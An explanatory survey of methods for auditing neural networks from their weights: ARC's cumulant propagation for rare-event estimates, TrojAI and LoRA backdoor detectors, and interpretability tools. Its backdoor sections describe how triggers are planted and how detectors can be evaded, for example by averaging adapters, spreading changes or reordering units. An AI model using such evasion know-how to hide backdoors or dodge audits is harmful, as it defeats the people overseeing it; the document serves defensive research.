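### Averages without samples

If the toy network's inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), their difference is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The average of ReLU(z) for a normal z with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π). For σ = √2, this is 1/√π, or about 0.56. Both units have this average, so the average of y is 2/√π, or about 1.13.

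This calculation requires no samples, whereas estimating the same average to within about 0.001 by sampling would require running the network about 727,000 times. The calculation also has none of the interval bound's slack, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are related.

The variance of y does depend on how the units are related. Each unit's output has a variance of about 0.68, so if the units were independent, the variance of y would be about 1.36. But when one unit is on, the other is off, which gives them a covariance of about −0.32. Adding twice this covariance gives the true variance of y, 0.73.

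Even the correct mean and variance don't describe y completely. A bell curve with that mean and variance would make y negative about 9% of the time, though a distance is never negative. It would also put the chance that y exceeds 4 at about 0.04%, when the true figure is 0.47%. In a deeper network these errors would carry over into later layers. To reduce them, the calculation has to track how far each distribution departs from a bell curve.

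### How cumulant propagation works

Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant describes either the lopsidedness of one variable or a relationship among two or three variables that their covariances don't measure. All cumulants above the second order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from it.

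ARC introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, and Wu and colleagues, most of them at ARC, developed it into an accurate method for wide MLPs with random weights. Their algorithm first chooses the highest order to track, K, and then works through the network:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the input. For independent standard normal inputs, every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
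2. At each weight matrix, it calculates the new cumulants exactly. The means are multiplied by the matrix once, the covariances twice (once for each of the two variables) and the third-order cumulants three times. In the toy network, this step gives both differences a variance of 2 and a covariance of −2.
3. At each layer of ReLU units, it approximates ReLU by a sum of Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to normal distributions. A formula then gives the cumulants of the outputs as a series, and the algorithm keeps only the first few terms.
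4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the last layer, where the means are the estimate.

The errors enter in the third step. For the covariance of the toy network's two units, the first term of the series gives −0.5, the first two give −0.34, and the full series gives −0.32. Later terms contain higher powers of the covariance before ReLU. In a random network with n units per layer, the covariance of two different units is typically around 1/√n, so the later terms quickly become negligible as the network gets wider.

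This does not work for a unit's variance (its covariance with itself), which doesn't shrink with width. Wu and colleagues therefore handle such terms separately, by also expanding the powers of ReLU. When K is odd, they also track one number that summarises the next order up. When they left out both adjustments, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes the general pattern as alternating between deduction, which carries out one step of a calculation exactly, and projection, which simplifies the result before it grows too large. The same approach works on some other random problems, such as estimating how many solutions a random 3-SAT puzzle has. A crude version treats the clauses as independent. Each clause is true for 7/8 of all inputs, so three clauses on four variables should have about 16 × (7/8)³ =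 10.7 solutions. The three-clause puzzle used earlier to build a network has exactly 10.

Estimating how many solutions a puzzle has is a different task from deciding whether it has any, which is the NP-complete problem. A good estimate can be a small positive number even when the puzzle has no solutions. For the same reason, an estimate that some behaviour is rare can't show that it never happens.

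### Cost and accuracy compared with sampling

The error of a sampling estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so reaching a typical error of ε takes about 1/ε² runs. Each run takes about n² operations for a network of width n and fixed depth, so the total is proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n.

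The theorem is proved only for polynomial activation functions, although Wu and colleagues expect it to extend to others such as ReLU. It holds on average over random weights when ε is at most about 1/n, and it treats depth as a constant. Because it also ignores constant factors, it doesn't show how wide a network must be before the algorithm has an advantage.

Wu and colleagues tested their algorithms at some realistic sizes, using ReLU networks of width 256, and measured error against an average over about 17 billion samples. With four hidden layers, the algorithms were more accurate than sampling for the same number of operations, at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold. With eight, the algorithms began to do worse than sampling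 once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

The method is somewhat slower in practice than its operation count suggests. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised them for the hardware.

Depth is a more basic difficulty. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows at most like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, so the bound would depend on the ratio of depth to width. The results of a public contest that ARC launched in 2026 with the competition platform AIcrowd are consistent with this conjecture. Its first main phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, a depth-to-width ratio of 1 to 8. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers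 then switched to networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, a ratio of 1 to 64, to make cumulant methods more competitive.

At that size the cumulant methods did far better. *Everything we tried*, by the contestant 504aldo, describes an entry that was then in around tenth place, with code written entirely by Anthropic's Claude. The entry tracks third-order cumulants and a rough version of the fourth-order ones. It beat plain sampling about 200-fold on the contest's score, which combines error and the amount of computation used. Leaving out even one layer's departure from a bell curve roughly quadrupled the final error.

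### Why sampling misses rare events

A safety audit is more concerned with very rare events than with averages. Suppose testers run a model on N random inputs and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/N, but they cannot claim a much lower bound with the same confidence.

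After a million tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in a million. For a service that answers 100 million prompts a day, that would mean 300 failures daily. Even this bound assumes that the test inputs resemble what users will send.

Sampling is also poor at estimating a rate well below 1/N. If the true rate is one hundredth of 1/N, the testers will see no failures about 99% of the time and will estimate a rate of zero. Otherwise they will usually see one failure and estimate a rate 100 times too high.

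Cumulant propagation can estimate the probability of a rare event without sampling one, because it calculates the shape of the output's distribution, including the tail. To test this, Wu and colleagues replaced the last layer of ReLU units with units that output 1 if their input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They tracked third-order cumulants in networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, using about as much computation as 5,695 forward passes.

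With that many samples, 1/N is about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% of the true probability even for events 100 times rarer, or about 1 in 570,000. Matching this accuracy by sampling would take about 6 million runs. The algorithm beat the other methods tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1/N.

The result is impressive, but the event was only that one number in a random network exceeded a threshold. The 30% is also an average over many networks, not a limit on the error for any one of them.

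A good estimate of a rare event's probability could also be useful in training. Ordinary training adjusts a model only in response to examples it has processed, so it may never correct a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs. Cumulant estimates change smoothly with the weights, so a developer could train a model to reduce the estimated failure rate directly. Wu and colleagues tried a simple version, training a small network to imitate a slightly larger random one without running either. The method worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

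### From random networks to trained ones

These cumulant results are all for networks with random weights, but people want to audit trained networks. The method works because the activations in a wide random network stay close to a bell curve, so the low-order cumulants contain nearly everything important. Training can make specific high-order cumulants matter too.

Low-order cumulants can miss a dependence between variables. For example, suppose two fair coin tosses are each scored as +1 or −1, and a third number is their product. Any two of the three numbers are independent, so every covariance is zero, and only a third-order cumulant reveals the connection. With nineteen tosses and their product, only a cumulant of order 20 reveals it. For a layer of 256 units, a full table of order-20 cumulants would have about 10⁴⁸ entries. A random network is very unlikely to contain a connection like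 this by accident, but training could produce one if it helps with the task.

ARC proposes giving the estimator "advice" about which high-order relationships to track. It compares the plan to a proof by induction, in which the random network at the start of training is the base case and the inductive step would be a method for updating the advice each time training changes the weights. ARC hopes eventually to use such an estimator to calculate the probability that a model will do something catastrophic, then train the model to lower that probability.

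The plan rests on the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that Eric Neyman set out in *ARC progress update* in 2025. According to the conjecture, every architecture has a "mechanistic" estimator that does at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation, provided that it also receives a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation must be no longer than the weights, but no human needs to be able to understand it. The estimator has to answer a randomly chosen question about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

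"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. Roughly, it means never assuming that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, returns 0 or 1 for each, and appears from its structure to return 1 half the time. If someone checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, a sampling estimate would be 100%. A mechanistic estimate would count the 100 known results and keep assuming 50% for the other 924, which gives about 55%. If the network does return 1 for every input, the explanation has to show why.

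Unlike Wu and colleagues' algorithm, a mechanistic estimator may therefore run some inputs through the network.

Sampling is so poor at estimating the probability of rare events that merely matching it would not be enough. However, ARC expects that an estimator which matches sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. Neyman gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability from a few million samples and multiply them to get 1 in 10¹⁸. Without that knowledge, one would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see one catastrophe.

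The case for the principle comes largely from mathematics and physics, where researchers have nearly always found a reason for a striking pattern eventually. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, the organisation's executive director, says it is very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He puts the chance that the explanation is not much harder to find than the phenomenon at less than 50%.

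ARC does not expect the weights alone to be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a model's weights this way, no efficient analysis of the finished file would help. ARC therefore wants to watch the whole training process and record each piece of structure as it forms. Neyman suggests that this might take about as much computation as the training. An auditor who receives only the weights file would not have this record.

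Users' prompts add a further complication because they don't follow a bell curve or any other known formula. ARC would estimate their distribution from samples of real prompts, then analyse mechanistically how the model transforms it. It would use sampling for the prompts but not for the model's behaviour, because training may have shaped the model to look good in tests, while nothing has shaped the prompts that way. ARC says it has spent very little time on this part of the plan.

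Progress on trained networks has been slow. At the start of 2026, the largest that ARC more or less fully understood had 32 weights. The next one it studied seriously has 432 weights, takes ten numbers as input, and outputs the position of the second largest with 95.3% accuracy. ARC's researchers worked out what five of its 16 hidden units do. One, for example, approximately stores the largest number from earlier in the sequence. But they could not use this to produce an estimate of the network's accuracy competitive with sampling, and said that doing so would be a major breakthrough. In a later overview, ARC said it did not fully understand any non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into advice.

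Christiano notes that nobody can yet analyse GPT-5.6's mechanisms to predict how often it will solve randomly generated mathematics problems, though it is easy to find out by running the model. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance this will be clear within six to twelve months.

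## Statistical detectors trained on collections of models

ARC's approach requires an explanation of each network, which nobody can yet supply for a large one. Statistical detectors need no explanation, only a collection of other models whose properties researchers already know. Most of this work follows four steps:

1. Researchers train many models, some with the property of interest and some without it.
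2. They reduce each model's weights to a list of numbers called features, such as the mean or the largest singular value of each matrix.
3. They fit a classifier to the features. A common choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.
4. They test the classifier on models that they did not use to fit it.

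The classifier learns whatever features correlate with the property in that collection, and nobody has to know why they do. This makes the method easy to apply, but it also makes it hard to tell whether the method will work on models from other sources.

### Predicting accuracy from 56 numbers

In an early large study from Google, *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 small image classifiers, 30,000 on each of four image datasets. They gave every network the same four-layer architecture, with 4,970 weights, and chose the learning rate, starting weights and other training settings at random. For each layer, they calculated the mean, variance, minimum, maximum, median and quartiles of the weights, and the same seven statistics for the biases.

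A set of decision trees used these 56 features to predict the accuracy of unseen networks, with an R² of 0.984 to 0.993 depending on the image dataset. Using all 4,970 weights as features gave slightly worse predictions.

The networks varied widely, which made the task easier, because it is easier to spot a network that failed to train than to tell a good network from a slightly better one. Many had learned almost nothing and were right about 10% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among ten categories. In one large group, the largest bias in the last layer was below 0.1 in every network that performed near chance and above 0.1 in all the others.

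Unterthiner and colleagues also tried their predictors on networks trained on a different set of pictures. The predicted accuracies were often far off, but the predictors still ranked the networks fairly well, putting pairs in the right order about 80 to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For much larger networks with a different architecture, they ordered 64 to 80% of pairs correctly.

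### How TrojAI built its collections

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to detect backdoors, which it calls trojans, in trained models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of competition rounds. For each round, the organisers trained a collection of clean and backdoored models on one kind of task. They published some of the models with labels so that teams could build detectors. They kept a test set on a government server, where teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours. Repeated submissions let teams tune their detectors to the test set, so the organisers also kept a third set to check for this.

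In one round, the models classified PDF files as malicious or harmless from 135 numerical properties, such as the number of pages. The organisers found the properties that most influenced a clean model's classifications and chose a combination of values for 3 to 30 of them as the trigger. They then gave some of the harmless training files those values, so that a model trained on these files would associate the trigger with harmless files.

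The organisers trained models from random starting weights when they had the resources. Fine-tuning every model from the same base would have made weight analysis much easier, because a detector could subtract the base and examine only the changes. For large language models, they had to fine-tune. They also released fewer labelled models in later rounds, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored.

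One team, from the research institute ICSI, calculated statistics of each model's weights and fitted decision trees to them. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, instead applied logistic regression to individual weights. Their AUROC scores on TrojAI's test sets were:

| Task | Weight statistics | Individual weights |
|---|---|---|
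| Image recognition | – | 0.99 |
| Object detection, round 10 | – | 0.96 |
| Object detection, round 13 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Language (question answering) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Reinforcement learning, two rounds | 0.99 and 0.95 | 1.00 and 0.89 |
| Malware detection, three rounds | 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 | – |

Both methods did badly in round 13. Huster and colleagues say that round's test models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution. Only one technique scored above 0.8, and it used trigger inversion, which requires running the model to search for an input that sets off the backdoor.

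### What made backdoors easier to find

Researchers can explain the trace that one common type of backdoor leaves in the weights. In this type, a trigger makes an image classifier assign any picture to one target class. The last layer calculates each class's score as a weighted sum of features, which are usually non-negative because they come from ReLU units. For the target class to score highest whatever else is in the picture, its score has to increase with a much wider range of features than the other classes' scores do. Its weights therefore tend to have an unusually large sum.

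A team at the University of California, San Diego, turned this into a detector. They added up each class's weights in the last layer and applied Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbour by the range of all the values. If five classes have sums of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.1, the result is 1.9/2.2, or 0.86, which strongly suggests that the last class is an outlier. The method needs a collection of models only to set the threshold for a suspicious result.

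ICSI's detector also became less accurate as the models grew, even with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. Reese and colleagues suggest that a small model has little spare capacity, so a backdoor requires large changes to individual weights, whereas a large model can spread the backdoor over many small changes. They caution that larger models also yield more features, which increases the risk of overfitting (fitting quirks of the training collection), and that different architectures are not strictly comparable. Still, they conclude that a backdoor's trace in the weights becomes statistically insignificant in large, complex models. They consider trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially once the models got bigger, and describe the security of large language models as an unsolved problem.

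Detectors improved when they could use more than summary statistics. On the PDF models, a team from the research institute SRI scored 0.67 with histograms of weights and singular values. A neural network that read the raw weights and ignored the order of the units scored 0.80. The team reached 0.91 by calculating how the weights would need to change to alter the model's output on inputs that contained triggers. This last method involves running the model, so it is not static analysis. It also didn't always help. On a difficult set of object-detection models, it scored 0.51.

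TrojAI's researchers also found weaknesses that nobody had planted. Models can learn false shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and attackers may be able to exploit these shortcuts like a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call them natural trojans. A model in a collection is labelled clean if nobody tampered with it, even if some pattern in the input reliably makes it fail. A classifier trained on these labels may therefore learn to recognise tampering but miss natural trojans that are equally dangerous.

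### A linear classifier on individual weights

Huster and colleagues first tested whether backdoored models have larger weight matrices overall, since they must react strongly to a small trigger. On one set of image classifiers, average matrix size identified backdoored models with 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. A detector given the size of each matrix separately was right 64% of the time. The sizes evidently contained some information about the backdoor, though the researchers had no strong explanation for why.

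Their main method starts from the weights themselves. For a set of models with the same architecture, it works as follows:

1. Subtract the weights of the shared base model, if there is one.
2. Divide each array of weights by its standard deviation.
3. Find the 25 arrays that best separate clean from backdoored models, then the 1,000 individual weights within them that do so best.
4. Fit a logistic regression to those 1,000 weights.

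Subtracting the base model's weights shifts every model by the same amount, so on its own it doesn't affect whether a linear classifier can separate the two groups. It helps when combined with the second step, which divides each model's changes by their standard deviation. If one model trained for longer and all its changes are twice as large, the division makes them comparable with those of other models. Without the subtraction, the base model's much larger weights would dominate the standard deviation.

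A detector trained on weights in their original order works when a given weight plays a similar role in every model, which is likely if the models all started from the same base. Networks trained from different random weights can store the same feature in different units. For these networks, Huster and colleagues sort the values in each array from smallest to largest. The lists (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.2, 0.3), so the order of the units no longer matters.

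Sorting the weights greatly improved detection on networks trained from scratch. It raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on classifiers of handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 on classifiers of traffic signs. It worsened detection on fine-tuned models, lowering the score on one architecture from 1.00 to 0.80, because sorting discards the position of every weight.

Some results did carry over to a new trigger. Huster and colleagues trained 400 classifiers of clothing images, using a checkerboard pattern as the trigger in some and a faint watermark in others. A detector fitted to one trigger and tested on the other scored between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting. But the models otherwise came from the same source, unlike those in round 13. The method also generally needs about 50 labelled models for each architecture.

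### Perfect scores on LoRA adapters

LoRA adapters seem well suited to this kind of detection. People share them in large numbers on sites such as Hugging Face, many modify the same base model, and each contains only the changes that fine-tuning made. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector for them that uses just 20 features.

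An attention layer has four main weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which tokens a head attends to, the value matrix determines what it copies, and the output matrix writes the result to the residual stream. The detector takes an adapter's change to each of these matrices in layer 21 and calculates five statistics:

- the largest singular value
- the overall size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries
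- the concentration, which is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all of them
- the entropy of the singular values, which is lower when a few of them dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is higher when a few entries are extreme

A change with singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 has a concentration of 0.7 and an entropy of 0.94. If all four were equal, the concentration would be 0.25 and the entropy 1.39. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoored adapters to be more like the first case, because a backdoor often teaches the model one simple response to one trigger, which takes few directions.

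Each of three small language models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, had its own logistic regression detector, trained on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. The trigger was either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and it appeared in 1, 3 or 5% of a backdoored adapter's training examples. None of the three detectors made a mistake on its 50 clean and 50 backdoored test adapters.

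No single statistic would have been enough for every model family. Overall size had an average AUROC of only about 0.6. Kurtosis scored 0.98 on Llama but only 0.79 on Gemma, where entropy was the best statistic. The adapters' weights sometimes also revealed what the backdoor did. The researchers translated the strongest direction in the output matrix of the Llama adapters into tokens and looked for words related to "HACK", the response they had planted. The first such word ranked about fifth on average when 5% of the training examples contained triggers. When only 1% did, the top 20 tokens usually included no such word, though the detector still caught those adapters.

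Even with no false positives on 50 clean adapters, the false positive rate could be as high as 6% by the 3/N rule, or 600 false alarms for every 10,000 clean adapters. A more serious limitation is that the test adapters had the same two triggers and came from the same training procedure as the adapters used to fit the detector.

### When the attack or the training method changes

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on attacks missing from the detectors' training collections. It used PADBench, a public library of 13,300 adapters made with several types of backdoor. The triggers include inserted sentences and particular sentence structures or writing styles.

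They compared their own detector, Z-PEFT, with two others. Z-PEFT calculates 16 spectral statistics for every attention head in every layer and fits a logistic regression to them. PEFTGuard, an older detector, feeds the complete weight changes to a neural network. The third detector was a five-feature version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' method. When they trained each detector on three attacks against a news classifier and tested it on a fourth, the average AUROC was 0.94 for Z-PEFT, 0.84 for PEFTGuard and 0.47 for the five-feature detector.

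The five-feature detector's result does not directly test the 20-feature version, especially as PADBench contains changes only to the query and value matrices. The new attack does not fully explain the result either, because the five-feature detector scored only 0.45, 0.41 and 0.64 on three of the four attacks even when Pitzalis and colleagues trained and tested it on the same attack. The statistics that had separated one collection of models perfectly contained little usable information in another.

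Z-PEFT scored 0.999 on new adapters of the kinds in its training collection, but 0.64 on one attack that it had not encountered. Its worst result was an AUROC of 0.26 on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank of each matrix during training, when the researchers left these out of the training collection. The detector usually rated the clean ones as more suspicious than the backdoored ones. It scored 1.00 once its training included AdaLoRA. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers must retrain PEFTGuard for each model architecture, because it accepts only inputs of a fixed size.

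*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows how a detector can succeed for the wrong reason. Sixteen participants fine-tuned adapters for the same language model and regularly averaged them with their neighbours' adapters. One participant, the attacker, trained an adapter to refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic". The researchers fitted a detector like that of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues to correctly labelled adapters. When the attacker ignored the neighbours' adapters, the detector found the backdoor with no false positives. When the attacker averaged adapters like everyone else, the detector caught 0 of 22 cases, although the backdoor still worked every time. The detector had learned to recognise adapters that had not been averaged with their neighbours'.

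The same researchers tried a method that compares each adapter with others from the same round of training, so it needs no labelled collection. It flagged more than a third of the honest adapters in every setting, because some adapter always differs most from the rest.

### What a clean result is worth

A detector's measured error rates apply to models made in the same way as its test collection. Suppose 1% of the adapters on a website have a backdoor, and a detector flags 95% of backdoored adapters and 5% of clean ones. If the adapters on the site resemble the collection, one that passes has about a 0.05% chance of having a backdoor. Now suppose half of the backdoors on the site are of a new kind, which the detector flags only 5% of the time, the same rate as for clean adapters. An adapter that passes then has a 0.53% chance of having a backdoor. The test roughly halves the risk, instead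 of cutting it by the factor of nearly 20 expected from the published error rates.

A larger and more varied collection makes such surprises less likely, as Z-PEFT's results with and without AdaLoRA suggest. Kabra and colleagues use a language model to read the weights, which lets the detector use more complicated patterns but still requires labelled examples. In both cases, the collection cannot include attacks that nobody has invented yet.

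Attackers can also design a backdoor to avoid a known detector, for example by spreading the change over more singular directions. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues think this might weaken the backdoor, but neither they nor Pitzalis and colleagues tested it. For some classes of network, the theorems on undetectable backdoors rule out any detector of this kind.

These detectors are most useful for deciding which of many models to examine first. They take minutes and don't require anyone to guess the trigger. A flag does not prove that a model is backdoored, because an unusual but harmless training method can also change the statistics, and the detector does not produce a trigger that someone could check. A clean result is weak evidence that a model of unknown origin has no backdoor.

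### Comparing a model with a known direction

The method in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (Fierro and Roger, 2025) needs far fewer models. It fine-tunes one copy of a model to show some behaviour and another copy to show the opposite, then subtracts the second copy's weights from the first's. This largely cancels the changes that both copies share, such as learning the format of the examples, and leaves a direction in the space of weights that represents the behaviour. Adding this direction to a model's weights strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it weakens the behaviour.

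The direction can also serve as a detector. Fierro and Roger computed a direction for "evil" behaviour and measured how closely the weight differences of other fine-tuned models aligned with it. They found signs that this can reveal emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They suggest that developers might monitor weights this way during training to catch rare behaviour that never appears in tests.

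They describe this evidence as preliminary. An advantage of the method is that the direction has a known meaning, because adding it to a model changes the model's behaviour. But the method requires the base model's weights, and it looks only for the behaviour that the researchers chose. Two sets of training data can also push the weights in similar directions for reasons unrelated to that behaviour, such as a shared topic or writing style. Users would therefore need to know how closely the weight changes from harmless fine-tuning align with the direction.

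### Testing whether two models are related

Weights give a much firmer answer about whether two models were trained independently or one derives from the other. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed tests for this in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. The basic idea is that every order of the hidden units in a layer is equally likely, because random starting weights favour no order and ordinary training treats all the units alike.

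To test whether models A and B are independent, a tester can measure how similar A's first unit is to B's first unit, A's second to B's second, and so on, and average the results. She then repeats the measurement for 999 random shuffles of A's units. If the models are independent, A's original order is no more likely than any shuffled order to give the highest similarity, so its chance of doing so is at most 1 in 1,000. If it does give the highest, the p-value is 0.001. If B is a fine-tuned copy of A, its units will normally still be in A's order, so the original order will give the highest similarity by a wide margin.

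This guarantee comes from the symmetry of the starting weights and the training procedure. It does not depend on a collection of example models or on the data used to train either model. Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to all 210 pairs among 21 openly available models and identified every related pair.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the basic test by reordering the units. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that first matches units with similar activations. It does not give exact p-values and requires running parts of the models, but it still works after such changes and can compare models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which parts Meta had kept. An auditor who identifies an unknown model's base this way can subtract the base's weights and focus on what changed.

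## Reading the mechanisms inside one model's weights

A statistical detector can flag a model without anyone knowing how the model works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out how it works by breaking the network into parts, working out what each part does, and describing how the parts combine to produce the output. Many start from the activations a network produces when run on chosen texts. Others start from the weights and try to derive statements about behaviour from the matrices.

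### What a head attends to and what it writes

An attention head's query and key matrices control where it attends, and its value and output matrices control what it writes. The individual numbers in them mean little, so Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrices together until both ends of the product are tokens. They did this for small transformers that have attention layers but no MLP layers, leaving token positions aside. In a model with one layer, each head yields two tables:

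1. To build the attention table, multiply the current token's embedding by the query matrix and an earlier token's embedding by the key matrix. The dot product of the results is the head's attention score for that pair. Repeating this for every pair gives a table with one row per current token and one column per earlier token.
2. To build the output table, multiply each earlier token's embedding by the value matrix, then the output matrix, then the unembedding matrix. The result shows how much the head raises or lowers the score of every possible next token when it attends to that earlier token.

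Both tables can be computed from the weights without any input text. Together they link an earlier token, the current token and the next token. In one model, for example, a head attends from "K" back to "Israel", which raises the score of "nes" as the next token, continuing the word "Knesset". The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues rely on tables of this kind.

The tables can also reveal mistakes that a tester might not think to look for. Suppose a head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and attending to "keep" raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay". Because the output table does not depend on the current token, the head must also raise the score of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their models.

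They also tried to summarise a whole table in a few numbers. Many heads seemed to copy, that is, to raise the score of whatever token they attend to. An eigenvector of the output table is a combination of tokens that the table multiplies by a single number, called the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, the tokens in the combination raise one another's scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying. Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof. For example, a two-token table with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but its first token lowers its own score.

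With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues say they understand a one-layer model the way someone understands a large database, in that they can look up any entry but nobody can hold all of it in mind.

Deeper models are much harder to read, because each head's input includes the output of heads in earlier layers. Two layers of 12 heads give 13 × 13 = 169 paths from an input token to the output, since a path can pass through any head in a layer or skip the layer. A model with 96 layers of 96 heads, the size of GPT-3, has more than 10¹⁹⁰ paths, even without counting its MLP layers. An MLP layer applies ReLU or a similar function between two matrices, so the matrices can't be multiplied into one. Elhage and colleagues had little success with MLP layers and called this a major weakness of their work.

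### Scoring directions against the vocabulary

The last step of the output table, multiplying by the unembedding matrix, works for any vector that a component adds to the residual stream. It gives every token a score that shows how much the component promotes or suppresses that token, if nothing later in the model changes the effect.

Take a model with three tokens and a residual stream of two dimensions. The unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "her", (−0.6, 0.8) for "his" and (0.8, 0.6) for "seven". A hidden unit adds the vector (2, 0) when it fires. Each token's score is a dot product:

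- "her": 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2
- "his": 2 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −1.2
- "seven": 2 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 1.6

If the residual stream contains nothing else, the softmax gives "her" a probability of 58%, "seven" 39% and "his" 2%. A reader might conclude that the unit responds to female subjects, though that wouldn't explain the high score for "seven". In a real model, a person or another language model has to decide what the highest-scoring tokens have in common.

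SVD can supply the vectors to score. It splits a matrix into pieces, each with an output direction and a strength (its singular value). For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) triples any input along (1, 1) and leaves any input along (1, −1) unchanged, so its strengths are 3 and 1. A researcher can take the strongest pieces of a layer's output matrix and score their output directions against the vocabulary. This requires no text, no forward passes and no training. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* reports that MLP matrices split into interpretable directions in this way, and *Beyond Components* finds directions for several separate computations inside a single attention head.

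One way to check these readings is to add a direction to the residual stream of a running model and see which tokens become more likely. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, did this with Google's 26-layer Gemma-2-2B on up to eight short texts. In the last layer, the correlation between the ranking of tokens by vocabulary score and the ranking by measured effect was 0.91 for MLP directions and 0.75 for attention directions. In the first six layers, the correlation for MLP directions was between −0.03 and 0.07. Later layers mostly use a direction written by an early layer as input, so its vocabulary scores are almost useless for predicting its effect.

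SVD has other limitations. Its directions are always perpendicular, and it can't produce more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. If a model uses 50 dimensions to represent 100 things, SVD has to mix them. The strongest directions may also matter little in practice. Manvi and Tajreen measured how much of a layer's output on real text lay along each direction. For an MLP layer in the middle of Gemma, the average direction from the whole matrix captured only 1.5 percentage points more of the output than a random direction, while directions from blocks of 512 columns captured 12.2 points more. *Small Singular Values Matter* finds signs of learning in some of the weakest directions, so a reader who looks only at the strongest ones would miss them.

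### Why large weights can be meaningless

In the three-token example, "seven" gets a high score because the vector has only two numbers, which cannot set three scores independently. No vector raises the score for "her" while leaving the other two at exactly 0, so the unit must also affect at least one of them.

The side effect may do little harm on real text. Suppose the unit fires only where a pronoun should come next, and another component that detects such places adds (0, −5). The scores become 2 for "her", −5.2 for "his" and −1.4 for "seven", which gives "her" a probability of 97% and "seven" 3%. The unit's connection to "seven" is as strong as before, but it now has little effect on the prediction.

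Language models have the same problem on a much larger scale. A feature is a direction in the activations that represents one recognisable thing, such as French text or a line break. Models appear to represent many more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. As a result, a large product of weights can connect two features that never act together on real text. Researchers call these connections interference weights.

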